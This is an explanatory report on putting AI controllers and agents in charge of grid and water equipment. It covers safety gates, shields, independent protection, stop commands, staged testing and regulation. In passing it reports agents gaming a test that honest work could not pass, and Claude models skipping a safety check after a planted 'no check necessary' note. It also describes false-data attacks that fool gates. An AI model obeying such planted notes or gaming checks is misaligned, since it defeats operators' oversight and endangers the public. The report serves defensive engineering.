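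AI agents are also less reliable on long tasks. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that an agent's errors can accumulate across steps, and that small errors can spread as agents pass work to each other. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a 50-step task has only about a 60% chance of finishing without an error. An operator who approves only the final result may have to find an error made 40 steps earlier.

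The percentages don't carry over to utilities, because Anthropic's models had instructions to attack something and Vaid's agents faced a test that honest work couldn't pass. Utilities should measure their own agents on their own tasks. The findings also provide little evidence about a small reinforcement learning controller with frozen settings, which can't read a colleague's records or reason that a valve is simulated. Such a controller can still exploit a bad reward, act on false data or make the same move at the same time as thousands of identical copies.

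None of these experiments or incidents shows an AI controller causing a blackout, contaminating water or stopping freight. The closest real cases are the shop and café agents that ordered far too much stock, and they mostly wasted money. The lack of a larger case is only mildly reassuring, because few AI systems have had direct control for long and such a case may be hard to recognise. After the Iberian blackout, some power plant owners couldn't tell investigators why their equipment had tripped. An AI controller's part in a failure would be at least as hard to establish without synchronised records of what it measured and did.

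## Limiting what the AI can do and taking back control

Many of the failures described so far would have done less harm if something else had limited the controller's actions. Designers usually start with a short list of permitted actions and bounds on their size and speed. They then add a safety gate, independent protection, a fallback and a stop command. None of these should need the AI's cooperation, because they matter most when the AI is wrong.

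### Permitted actions

An AI that schedules three pumps may need only to start them, stop them and set their speed. A gateway between the AI and the pumps' programmable logic controller (PLC) can accept those commands for those pumps and refuse everything else. The AI should not be able to change alarm thresholds, protection settings or its own limits, because changing any of them could hide a problem without fixing it.

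Each command then needs limits. The gateway might accept pump speeds from 60% to 100%, and changes of up to 5 percentage points a minute. As with pressure surges, the rate limit has to cover the total change over a period. Commands should also expire. If the gateway keeps a new speed for only ten minutes unless the AI renews it, a crashed AI can't leave a pump at the wrong speed all night.

These limits belong in the gateway or the PLC, since a language model may not follow written instructions. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky (2026) similarly argues that broadband operators need to cap what an agent can do before a person signs off.

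Fixed limits don't adjust to conditions elsewhere on the grid. An extra 20 MW from a power plant may be harmless at 3 am but overload a line at 6 pm, so something also has to check each proposal against the current state of the grid.

### The safety gate

A common design for a safety gate replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest action that satisfies every limit:

allowed action = the action a in S that makes |a − p| smallest

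Here p is the AI's proposal and S is the set of actions that satisfy all the limits.

Suppose an AI proposes raising a hydroelectric plant's output by 50 MW. The line from the plant has room for 30 MW more, and the plant can change its output by at most 20 MW in each five-minute step. The set of allowed changes, S, therefore runs from a cut of 20 MW to an increase of 20 MW. The closest value in S to the proposed increase is 20 MW, so the gate allows 20 MW. It would have passed a proposed increase of 15 MW unchanged.

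A gate that limits each machine separately can unbalance the grid. If the AI tells one plant to raise its output by 50 MW and another to lower its output by 50 MW, total supply stays the same. But if the gate cuts the increase to 20 MW and allows the full decrease, the grid ends up 30 MW short. The gate has to treat the balance between the plants as one of its limits, so that it allows 20 MW up and 20 MW down.

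Sometimes no action satisfies every limit, so S is empty and the formula has no answer. For example, if the line is overloaded by 30 MW, the plant has to cut at least 30 MW, but it can change by only 20 MW in one step. Software that does nothing whenever this happens would leave the line overloaded.

Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limit can be exceeded. If the 20 MW limit protects the turbine and the line can stand the overload for 15 minutes, the gate can cut 20 MW now and 10 MW five minutes later, and alert an operator. If the line could stand it for only three minutes, the gate would need a stronger prepared action, such as disconnecting the plant.

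The closest permitted action may also be a bad one. If the grid needs 10 MW less and the AI mistakenly proposes 50 MW more, the gate allows 20 MW more, which is a smaller change but still in the wrong direction. A large correction is therefore a good reason to switch to the fallback.

Tight limits can remove the benefit of using an AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter. India has adopted the report's text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

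### Shielding a learned controller

Researchers often call a gate around a reinforcement learning controller a shield. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in simulation. A neural network proposed actions, and the shield simulated each action one step ahead and blocked it if the simulation showed a line overloading. To make the task harder, Malik took a line out of service in each run. The table gives averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps each on a small grid.

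| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 50 | 121% of limit | None |
| RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level RL with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield, which vetoes unsafe actions, tripled the survival time, but lines still overloaded. A veto can stop an AI from making things worse, but it can't relieve an overload that the lost line has already caused. Malik's formula picks the safe action that needs the fewest changes to the AI's proposal, which suits switches because they can only be open or closed. According to the implementation notes, however, the shield replaces a vetoed action with no action, which probably explains some of the overloads.

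In the two-level controller, the network chose from a short list of switching actions that Malik had defined, and the shield intervened only about once every four runs. This is some support for starting with a short list. But Malik doesn't report how the two-level controller performed without the shield when lines were lost, so the shield's contribution is unclear. On a 118-bus grid, even plain RL without a shield completed every run, so that test provides little evidence about the shield's value.

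### When the gate and the AI use the same false data

A gate that simulates an action needs data on the current state of the grid. If that data comes from the same measurements the AI uses, one false reading can cause errors in both.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. The operator had limited their output to keep voltages down, and each request was to let a few of them export more. A conventional gate estimated the present voltages, simulated how much the extra exports would raise them, and approved the request if no voltage would end up more than 5% above normal. Xia then simulated an attacker who made small false changes to the solar installations' readings, which the standard checks for bad data usually missed.

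The table shows how several gates performed. Every request was close to the limit, which makes the test demanding.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad-data check | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reading the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
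| Comparing the estimate with customers' meters | 58% | 4% |
| Predicting from customers' meters | 3% | 21% |
| Same, with a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

Wider margins mostly blocked safe requests. Rereading the same devices didn't help because the attacker could send false readings again. Independent evidence did help, in this case readings from up to four customers' electricity meters that the attacker didn't control.

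The gate worked best when it predicted voltage directly from those meters. Suppose the voltage at one house is 4.3% above normal, but false data puts it at 3.6%, and the request would add 1%. The ordinary gate predicts 4.6% and approves the request. The independent gate starts from the house meter's reading of 4.3%, predicts 5.3% and refuses. Only checking whether the meter agrees with the estimate is weaker, because a gap of 0.7% could be meter error. Mixing the meter readings into the estimate also worked less well. When Xia tuned mixing and direct prediction to refuse about the same share of safe requests, mixing let through 32% of unsafe requests and direct prediction let through 8%.

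Xia then let the attacker adapt to the new gate, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. The simulation still used the solar installations' own reports of their output. If an installation with a maximum of 1,000 kW is limited to 200 kW but reports 950 kW, the simulation predicts an increase of at most 50 kW, while the real increase could be 800 kW. Starting the simulation from the operator's 200 kW limit closed this gap. The adapted attack then succeeded 20% of the time, which is still too often for a gate to be the last defence.

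Innocent mistakes in the network records were also hard to catch. When the records put a solar installation on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters were less independent here because the gate used the same records to work out which phase each meter was on. A trial step helped because the gate could apply a quarter or half of the request and compare the actual rise with the prediction.

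TwinGridShield, another gate for AI agents, has a similar weakness. According to Xia, it let through no actions that were unsafe by its own rule, but it accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the line ratings in its model were 20% too high.

Xia also tested whether AI agents would check independent evidence without being forced to. Three Claude models could read the customers' meters, and they usually did. Under the ordinary attack, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. But when the request included a note that no check was necessary, two of the models approved unsafe requests, and one of them did so twice without reading a meter.

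In a further test, two of the models could call the independent gate as a tool, and they did so in 93% and 100% of runs. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because almost all the remaining violations were requests the gate had wrongly approved. A simple script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, though the compulsory gate also blocked all the script's safe requests. For the AI models, the requirement reduced the power released in safe cases by 2 to 5 percentage points, which seems a small loss for not having to rely on an agent to call the gate.

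The results come from one simulated network. Reading meters on demand takes minutes, so this remedy suits decisions like raising a solar export limit, but not frequency control. Refused requests go to an operator, who then has more to review, although Xia expects few refusals when voltages are well below the limit.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the AI

Protection has to work even when the AI, the gate and their data are all wrong. ISA SafeSec (2024) divides a typical protective function into a sensor, a controller that decides, and a device that acts, such as a shutdown valve. All three should be separate from the AI's equipment.

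Suppose a controller lets a tank get too full once a year, and the overflow protection fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 100 years. But if the controller and the protection rely on the same level sensor, and that sensor reads low once in 20 years, the tank will overflow at least once in 20 years, however good the rest of the protection is.

Some industries' standards require protective systems to be separate from control systems. A rule for industrial heating equipment on nlfnorm.cz requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of the process control system. The two systems may exchange information only if this can't compromise safety.

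An AI can also weaken protection without changing it. If it keeps the tank fuller to save money, and the protection then has to act ten times a year instead of once, the expected time between overflows drops from 100 years to ten. Staff should therefore count how often the protection acts before and after they install the AI, and treat an increase as a fault even if the protection works every time.

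### What the safety standards currently say

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. The current edition dates from 2010. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* says the standard does not recommend AI above safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four levels. But the relevant entry is narrower than that summary suggests. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives its name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It covers software that corrects faults in a safety system and doesn't rule out using AI to set pump speeds with conventional protection as a backup.

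TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I, which includes the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network. Class II needs extra design and testing methods. The report, published in 2024, describes class III as having no known adequate methods at that time. It predicts that deep learning models will fall more often into class II or III.

The report's example scheme also considers how the AI is used. An AI inside a safety function, or one that could affect it indirectly, should learn only during development. An AI may keep learning in service if engineers have separated it from the safety function and limited what it can do, so that it has no effect on that function. This matters for products like RLCore's, which adapt while they run. If such a controller could make the safety function act more often, it would no longer count as separate.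 Whether it can keep learning may therefore depend on how tightly its actions are limited.

The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. BSI's consultation draft of Part 1 covers class I software, and class II only in combination with a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft of Part 3, on software, also mentions class III, so the two drafts don't quite match and the final wording may differ.

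ISO/IEC's new document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to cover conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Most utilities would want this arrangement. ISO/IEC still listed the document's part on examples as a committee draft in April 2026.

For now, a buyer should be careful with any claim that a learned controller is certified to IEC 61508. The draft of Part 1 allows integrity levels for hardware that runs any class of AI, including class III. A vendor could therefore have a certificate for the computer but nothing comparable for the model, so the buyer should ask which parts the certificate covers.

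### A fallback that is ready to take over

TR 5469 suggests a conventional backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, and notes that the monitor has to act while a safe state can still be reached. Suppose water enters a tank at 500 cubic metres an hour through a valve that takes ten minutes to close. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, about 42 cubic metres will still enter. The backup controller has to start closing the valve while the tank has room for that much water, plus an allowance for delays, even though the level is still within its limit.

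The AI also has to keep the system in a condition that the fallback can manage. An AI that acts every few seconds might safely run a line at 98% of its limit, while a fallback that acts every five minutes needs the line to stay below 95%. Making the AI keep the line below 95% too gives up some capacity, but without that cap the fallback may fail just after it takes over.

A conventional controller left on standby while the AI is in charge can overreact when it takes over. Many of these controllers act on a running total of past errors, as AGC does. If the AI holds the pressure at 3.3 bar overnight while the standby controller's target is 4 bar, the total keeps growing, and the controller may open the valve much too far when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the standby controller so that its output matches the valve's actual position. This is called bumpless transfer,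 and a buyer should ask to see it demonstrated.

### Stopping the AI

A stop command has to deal with whatever the AI has already started. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes this point about water utilities. Consider an AI agent that has changed the pressure at a pumping station, scheduled a second pump to start in five minutes and asked another agent to order chemicals. When the operator presses stop, the system should go through these steps:

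1. Halt new actions. The gateway refuses all further commands from the AI and from any other agent working for it. It doesn't ask the AI to stop.
2. Cancel pending actions. The gateway removes the second pump's start from the PLC's schedule, and staff cancel the chemical order. This works only if the gateway has a record of every unfinished command and delegated task.
3. Hold or restore each setpoint. Engineers choose in advance which setpoints stay where they are and which return to a known safe value.
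4. Hand over the current state. The operator's screen shows what is running, what the system cancelled, which limits are close and when the next decision is due.
5. Confirm the result. The system checks the pumps' status contacts and the flow meters, because a message that the PLC received a command doesn't prove that a pump stopped.

Holding a setpoint can be risky because the process continues to change. A battery with 40 megawatt-hours left will be empty in two hours if its setpoint stays at 20 MW. Every held setpoint therefore needs a time limit, after which the fallback or a person has to set a new value.

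The stop command may fail, for example because the network between the control room and the pumping station is down. Staff then need a way to stop the equipment without that network, such as the wall switch on the pump panel. The accident in Sandy showed that a manual setting can bypass other safeguards, so the switch must not bypass the protection too. Tsipursky would begin safety testing with a failed stop command, which is sensible because an ordinary demonstration doesn't test this backup. After any stop, the AI should stay off until a person turns it back on, even if the network recovers.

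### When stopping is dangerous

Some operations are safe before they start and after they finish, but not halfway through. For example, an AI might be moving 30 MW of production from one power plant to another on an island that uses 300 MW. Stopping it after it has lowered the first plant's output but before it has raised the second's would leave the grid short of a tenth of its power. Stopping a changeover between two pumps could leave neither running, and cutting power to a large pump can cause a pressure surge.

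Designers can group such commands into one operation and mark the points where it can safely stop. If a stop command arrives between those points, the PLC completes or reverses the operation according to a fixed rule, without input from the AI. The rule needs a time limit so that completing the operation can't delay the stop indefinitely. A separate emergency stop should still act at once when someone near the equipment is in danger.

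Whether a person or an automatic fallback should take over from the AI depends on how much time there is before something goes wrong. Suppose the voltage in an area will go out of range 90 seconds after the AI stops, and drills show that an operator who has only been watching needs four minutes to understand the situation. The automatic fallback has to take over at once, and the operator can take control from it later. If the AI was managing a water tank that will last several hours, the operator can take over directly.

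A fallback is a poor choice if it shares the fault that stopped the AI. If a tank's level sensor fails, a conventional controller that uses the same sensor could overfill the tank as easily as the AI could. The PLC should instead switch off the filling pumps and call a person, who has until the tank runs low to measure the level by hand and restart the pumps.

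## Testing in stages before and after the handover

Limits and a fallback reduce the harm an AI can do, but the operator still has to find out how often it goes wrong. Testing normally starts in a simulator and moves towards the real plant, with the AI gaining a little more authority along the way. CISA and its partners recommend roughly this order. They would start on dedicated test equipment, where rough simulations let developers make changes quickly, then attach real hardware, and only then try the AI in production.

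### From the simulator to the plant

The table gives a fuller sequence. An operator should write down the conditions for each stage before that stage starts, because a team that has spent a year on a pilot can usually find a reason to continue.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Bad decisions in thousands of invented situations | Mistakes in the simulator | The AI stays within limits in situations its developers haven't seen | It breaks a hard limit, which means a redesign |
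| 2. Replay of past events | How it copes with real, messy data | What would have happened next | It does at least as well as the existing control in every recorded incident | The records contain conditions that the simulator lacks |
| 3. Real controllers attached to a simulator | Delays, wrong units, failed restarts | Wear and other surprises in the plant | Limits, stop command and fallback work every time | A command arrives late or wrong |
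| 4. Shadow mode | Faults in live data; disagreements with the existing control | The effects of its own actions | Staff can explain every large disagreement | Live conditions leave the tested range |
| 5. Advisory mode | Whether its advice works, and why staff reject it | How it does when nobody filters out its mistakes | Staff have stopped finding serious errors in its advice | Staff catch dangerous advice |
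| 6. Closed loop, narrow limits | What its actions do over weeks | Behaviour outside those limits | It has run through every season without causing a protection trip | Protection acts, or gate interventions pass a set number |
| 7. Closed loop, wider limits | Performance in more conditions | Most rare events | Monitoring never ends | Same triggers as stage 6; return to the old limits |

Developers need to save some simulated situations for a final test, because an AI or a gate tends to do better on the cases used to adjust it. Xia tuned several safety gates to refuse 10% of safe requests, but they refused 15% to 18% of the safe requests in new cases.

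Replay has a gap too, because the record doesn't show the effects of actions that only the AI would have taken. If a tank drained all afternoon but the AI would have started a pump at 2 pm, the levels recorded after 2 pm no longer apply. Engineers can recalculate them for a single tank from the flows in and out, but for a grid they need a simulator, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the replay.

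Attaching a real PLC to a simulator exposes more mundane faults. The simulator sends the PLC the signals that sensors would send and reads the PLC's commands. If the AI sends a pump speed of 80, meaning 80%, and the PLC uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, the pump slows to 8%. A software-only test could easily miss this, since the same team may have written both the code that sends the command and the code that receives it.

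Shadow mode hides mistakes that build up. Suppose the AI would pump 240 cubic metres a day too little into the tank from the earlier examples. In shadow mode, the existing controller keeps refilling the tank, so each of the AI's decisions starts from a healthy level. Once the AI was in charge, the tank would lose the 800 cubic metres above its minimum in a little over three days unless the AI reacted to the falling level, which shadow mode doesn't test.

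In advisory mode, both the AI and the staff affect the results. The savings at the Jacobs water plants, for example, don't show what would have happened if staff had followed the advice they rejected.

In the first closed-loop stage, an operator might let the AI adjust one of three pumps, between 75% and 85% of full speed, on weekdays when staff are on site. The operator can compare the AI with the old controller by alternating them weekly. The operator should widen one limit at a time, so that staff know which change to reverse. Before widening the speed range, the operator also has to test the new range in the simulator, because months of running at 75% to 85% provide no evidence about how the AI performs at 60%.

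Grid companies in North America may find the formal route to a live trial slow. NERC's white paper *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) explains that a utility can seek a formal field test only after a request to write or change a reliability standard has been approved. The utility therefore has to know which gap in the standards it is addressing before it tests anything. The paper proposes regional trials of AI and other technologies outside that process. These trials are only a concept so far, but utilities that shared their results would learn about more unusual events than any one of them would see alone.

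### How many trials are enough

Suppose a controller gets a share p of its decisions dangerously wrong. If the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that:

failure rate < 3 / n

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The first figure comes from the rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures as three divided by the number of trials. The rule is slightly too pessimistic for very small tests. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives a maximum failure rate of 30%, while the exact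 figure is 26%.

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would pass 30,000 in 104 days. But those decisions aren't independent. On a calm Tuesday, the controller faces almost the same situation 288 times, and if it can handle the first it can probably handle the rest. A standard correction from survey statistics is:

independent trials per day = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

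Here m is the number of decisions a day and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is only 0.1, a day's decisions count as about ten independent trials, and reaching 30,000 takes eight and a half years. If all of a day's decisions succeed or fail together, it takes 82 years. Nobody can measure r for failures that haven't happened yet, so 104 days is the most optimistic estimate.

The same problem affects laboratory tests. In one of Xia's experiments, AI agents caused no violations when given 174 unsafe requests. Xia puts the upper bound on their failure rate at 2.1%, using a slightly stricter method than the rule above, which gives 1.7%. But the 174 trials covered only 29 grid situations, each tested on three models under two kinds of attack. Counting each situation once raises the bound to about 10%.

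Rare events are even harder to test for. If a severe storm has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, a one-year pilot has a 90% chance of missing it, and a ten-year pilot still has about a 35% chance. Running the pilot at ten sites for one year helps only if the sites have different weather, because sites with the same weather would all get the storm or all miss it.

Independent protection reduces the number of trials needed. If the operator can accept one overflow in 10,000 operations, and the overflow protection fails one time in 100 when needed, the controller can fail up to one time in 100. Testing this takes about 300 trials of the controller and 300 of the protection, provided the two don't fail for the same reason.

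### Building rare cases on purpose

Since a pilot will probably miss the worst conditions, engineers have to create them. They can take the worst storm on record, raise the rainfall by 20%, move the peak to an hour when one pump is out for repair, and cut the power to another. Such faults occur together in real storms, so testing one fault at a time leaves out the difficult cases.

Sensors fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. A reading that drops to zero is easy to notice, but one that freezes at its last value looks normal, and one that drifts slowly, as at Taum Sauk, may look normal for weeks. To test communication delay, engineers can hold back the readings by 5 seconds, then 10, then 20, and so on until the controller starts to overshoot. If it overshoots at 40 seconds, the live system might switch to its fallback when the delay reaches 20.

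Unusual network layouts quickly become too numerous to test one by one. A grid with 46 lines has 1,035 ways to lose two of them and 15,180 ways to lose three, so engineers need a way to search for the bad ones. They should also test with errors in the network records. For example, Xia gave one line 60% more impedance than the records showed, and moved a section of the network to a different supply without updating the records.

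The simulation should also include the other controllers. If two controllers each measure a voltage that is 2% low, and each raises it by 2%, the voltage ends up 2% high. Both may then lower it, and the voltage keeps swinging. Testing either controller alone would not reveal this fault.

Tests close to the limit, like Xia's, find weaknesses quickly but overstate how often the system would fail in ordinary service. To estimate the real rate, engineers have to account for how often the tested conditions occur. If the AI gets through 150 different simulated storms without a failure, its failure rate in such storms is below 2%. If one such storm arrives every ten years, the AI should fail in a storm less than once in 500 years. That figure depends on the simulator modelling storms accurately, which few people have had much chance to check.

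The tests also define the conditions in which the AI may operate. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend borrowing a practice from vehicle safety, in which engineers specify the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For a pump controller, the conditions might include rainfall no higher than the maximum tested and no more than one pump out of service.

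### What tests of AI agents have found

Published tests of AI agents for the grid measure whether an agent can do an engineer's study in simulation. None of the tests below puts an agent in charge of live equipment.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) had agents look for the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a small simulated grid with 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could simulate 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. A separate program, hidden from the agent, calculated the right answer and gave credit only for pairs the agent had simulated. The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid.

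| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported | Severity of the worst pair found, compared with the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: pick the most heavily loaded lines | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

The fixed rule beat every language model, even though the agents could call the same ranking as a tool. Random choice scored 93% in the last column, so a vendor who quotes only that kind of figure has shown little. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one run in eight. None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads, although they had a tool for that too. The simulation left out voltage limits, and newer models may search better, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with a fixed rule, using the model the vendor is offering.

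Agents did better on narrower tasks. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude agents a faulty computer model of a solar farm. Each agent could change four settings and had five attempts to make the model pass eight tests. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another task, agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven.

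All ten runs used the same case, so they measure how consistent an agent is on one problem, not how it would handle another. On one of the three faults, all five models estimated the lowest voltage about 2 to 6 percentage points too high, which made the fault look milder than it was. The simulation then gave the correct value.

Haiku's failures came mostly from trouble running the simulation software, not from misjudging the faults. Picault and Goubet plan to separate these causes at the French grid operator RTE by testing the tools without an AI, then the agent's use of them, and then how well the whole system serves engineers. Reasoning can also fail when the tools work. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled with questions about several devices, often after retrieving the evidence they needed.

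The way researchers run a test can bias it too. *AgentiGrid* (2026), which covers 120 sessions on a simulated 10,000-bus grid, used Claude to check the prompts, so it left Claude out of the results. It also warns that two simulation programs may give different results for reasons unrelated to the agent.

A fixed set of problems can't show how an agent will behave after someone changes its instructions or tools. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a test bed for language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt or a tool, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The announcement reports no results, but a utility could apply both methods to its own digital twin.

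### Monitoring after the handover

The first sign of trouble may be a change in the data the AI receives. If 1% of flow readings fell outside the range of the training data during testing, and 6% do now, either the sensor or the demand has changed. Staff should also watch for unusual combinations of readings, which an autoencoder can detect. CISA and its partners suggest checking the AI's outputs too, with control limits that flag unusual recommendations.

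The weekly number of gate interventions needs an upper and a lower limit. If the gate corrected the AI an average of 20 times a week during the trial, later counts would usually vary between about 11 and 29 by chance alone. A count of 40 suggests that the AI no longer fits the plant, while a count of zero may mean that the gate has stopped working.

Operator overrides are harder to interpret. A drop in overrides could mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped paying attention, so operators should record a reason for each override, and a supervisor should check a sample of the AI decisions that operators did not override.

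Near misses give an earlier warning than failures because there are more of them. The operator has to define them in advance, for example as any time the tank comes within 50 cubic metres of its minimum. If they rise from 5 a year to 20, something has very probably changed, even if the tank has never run dry.

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system. A plant might set its threshold at three gate interventions in an hour. They also recommend keeping an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on it, and logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and ordinary programs.

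Like an anomaly detector, a controller needs retesting after any change to the model or the equipment, but how much depends on the change. After staff replace a sensor with an identical one, the controller might need only a few days in shadow mode. A larger pump changes how the plant responds, so engineers have to update the simulator and restart testing there. A new model should go through every stage again, though some can be shorter. The tests should include every past failure, the rare cases and some situations the developers haven't seen.

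Suppliers can also change a model without the utility doing anything. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues note that updates to a hosted model can change what an agent does on the same task. A utility that uses a hosted model should have a contract that fixes the version and gives the utility time to retest before an update.

### Whether a controller should keep learning

The argument for letting a controller keep learning in service is that conditions change, as they did in the river at Drayton Valley, and a controller that has stopped learning may gradually get worse.

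The main objection is that each update makes the controller slightly different. A controller that updates every night makes only 288 decisions per version, so even if those decisions were independent, a perfect day would show only that the version fails on less than about 1% of them. Supporters can reply that engineers should test the learning process instead of each version. They could run it through 300 simulated years, and if it never learned anything dangerous, the chance of it doing so in a given year would be below 1%. This is reasonable if the simulator is good, but the researchers at Drayton Valley didn't have one.

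Learning can also hide a fault. If a sensor drifts over several months, a frozen controller's predictions get steadily worse and someone investigates. A learning controller may adapt to the false readings and still look accurate. Running a frozen copy in shadow mode next to it would help, because staff could see from a growing gap between the two controllers' decisions that something had changed, although not whether it was the river or the sensor.

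The disagreement is mostly about how much protection the fixed limits can guarantee. They are probably enough for aeration, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. They offer less protection with drinking-water chemicals or grid voltage, where a series of individually acceptable settings may still do harm.

A safer arrangement for those uses is to let a copy of the model learn from live data, test it, and release it as a new frozen version. CISA and its partners similarly advise operators to keep updating models with new plant data but to validate them in simulation before deployment. Where AI changes control logic directly, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene. The drawback of frozen versions is that they don't adapt between releases. If the river changes within a week during the spring thaw, a monthly release will be out of date, and the plant may need weekly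 releases or a separate model for that season.

AI agents can change without retraining. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies new grid connections and adds lessons from its mistakes to its own prompt. When its developers rechecked it on 56 scenarios, it passed 49. So an operator who has ruled out learning in service also needs to ask whether an agent keeps notes or memories between tasks, and to retest the agent when these change.

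## Rules on who may hand over control and who answers for it

After a controller passes its tests, the operator must still check whether the law allows the controller to act alone. None of the binding rules below requires a person to approve each AI action or bans closed-loop control outright. The rules differ in which systems they cover and how much they require of the operator.

The pressure valve from the water examples normally supplies a district at 4 bar, and an AI lowers the setpoint by up to 0.7 bar overnight to reduce leaks. If the AI keeps the pressure low during a fire, the hydrants may not deliver enough water.

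### What nine agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the closest thing to an international position on AI in operational technology (OT). It is voluntary and its disclaimer rules out any new legal requirement, so no regulator can fine a utility just for ignoring it.

The nine agencies mainly recommend limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. That wording allows some closed-loop control, but the agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. In its own summary, NSA (2025), one of the nine, asks for a human in the loop only in "critical decisions", so nobody would need to approve a routine overnight change to the valve. The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

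One reason given for keeping a person involved is that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, but waiting for a person's approval makes the response even slower. Conventional controls make more sense where speed is the problem.

The fallback thresholds and separate AI logs mentioned under testing also come from this guidance. For example, the valve might return to 4 bar if pressure for the customer at the highest elevation falls below 1.5 bar. The log should record the AI's inputs and outputs with the time of each. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the log gains about 105,000 entries a year, which is easy to store.

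The guidance says, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but it doesn't specify which humans. It advises companies to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident.

The advice on contracts is that suppliers should disclose the AI in their products and where the model runs, and should warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control whether AI features are on. This matters because some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a utility could acquire an AI controller without deciding to.

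The agencies admit that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. They give no figures for the thresholds and don't define a critical decision, so each utility has to set its own thresholds and definition.

### Grid rules in North America

NERC's reliability standards are binding, and in the United States a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. They apply to the high-voltage grid. State regulators oversee most local distribution, including the automatic switching that restores power after a fault.

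NERC requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with people it has certified. A transmission operator must keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions to others. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI can draft one but a person has to give it.

A certified operator does not have to approve each change made by automatic generation control (AGC). A learned controller that did the same job would probably count as automatic control too, so the same would apply to it. An AI agent that messaged a power plant and told it to shut down would be much harder to defend, because it would be doing the certified operator's job.

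The cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A controller that sends setpoints every few seconds would very likely be covered, but an advisory system that reviews tomorrow's outages might not be. For the more important systems, companies must record which software is installed, authorise changes to it and check that the security controls still work after each change.

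These rules fit badly with a model that keeps learning. If every new set of learned parameters counts as a software change, a controller that updates nightly needs 365 authorisations a year, compared with 12 for one that updates monthly. It isn't clear that new parameters do count. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by the training company HSI, notes that the CIP standards were not written with self-learning systems in mind. A company should settle the question with its auditor before it installs the controller.

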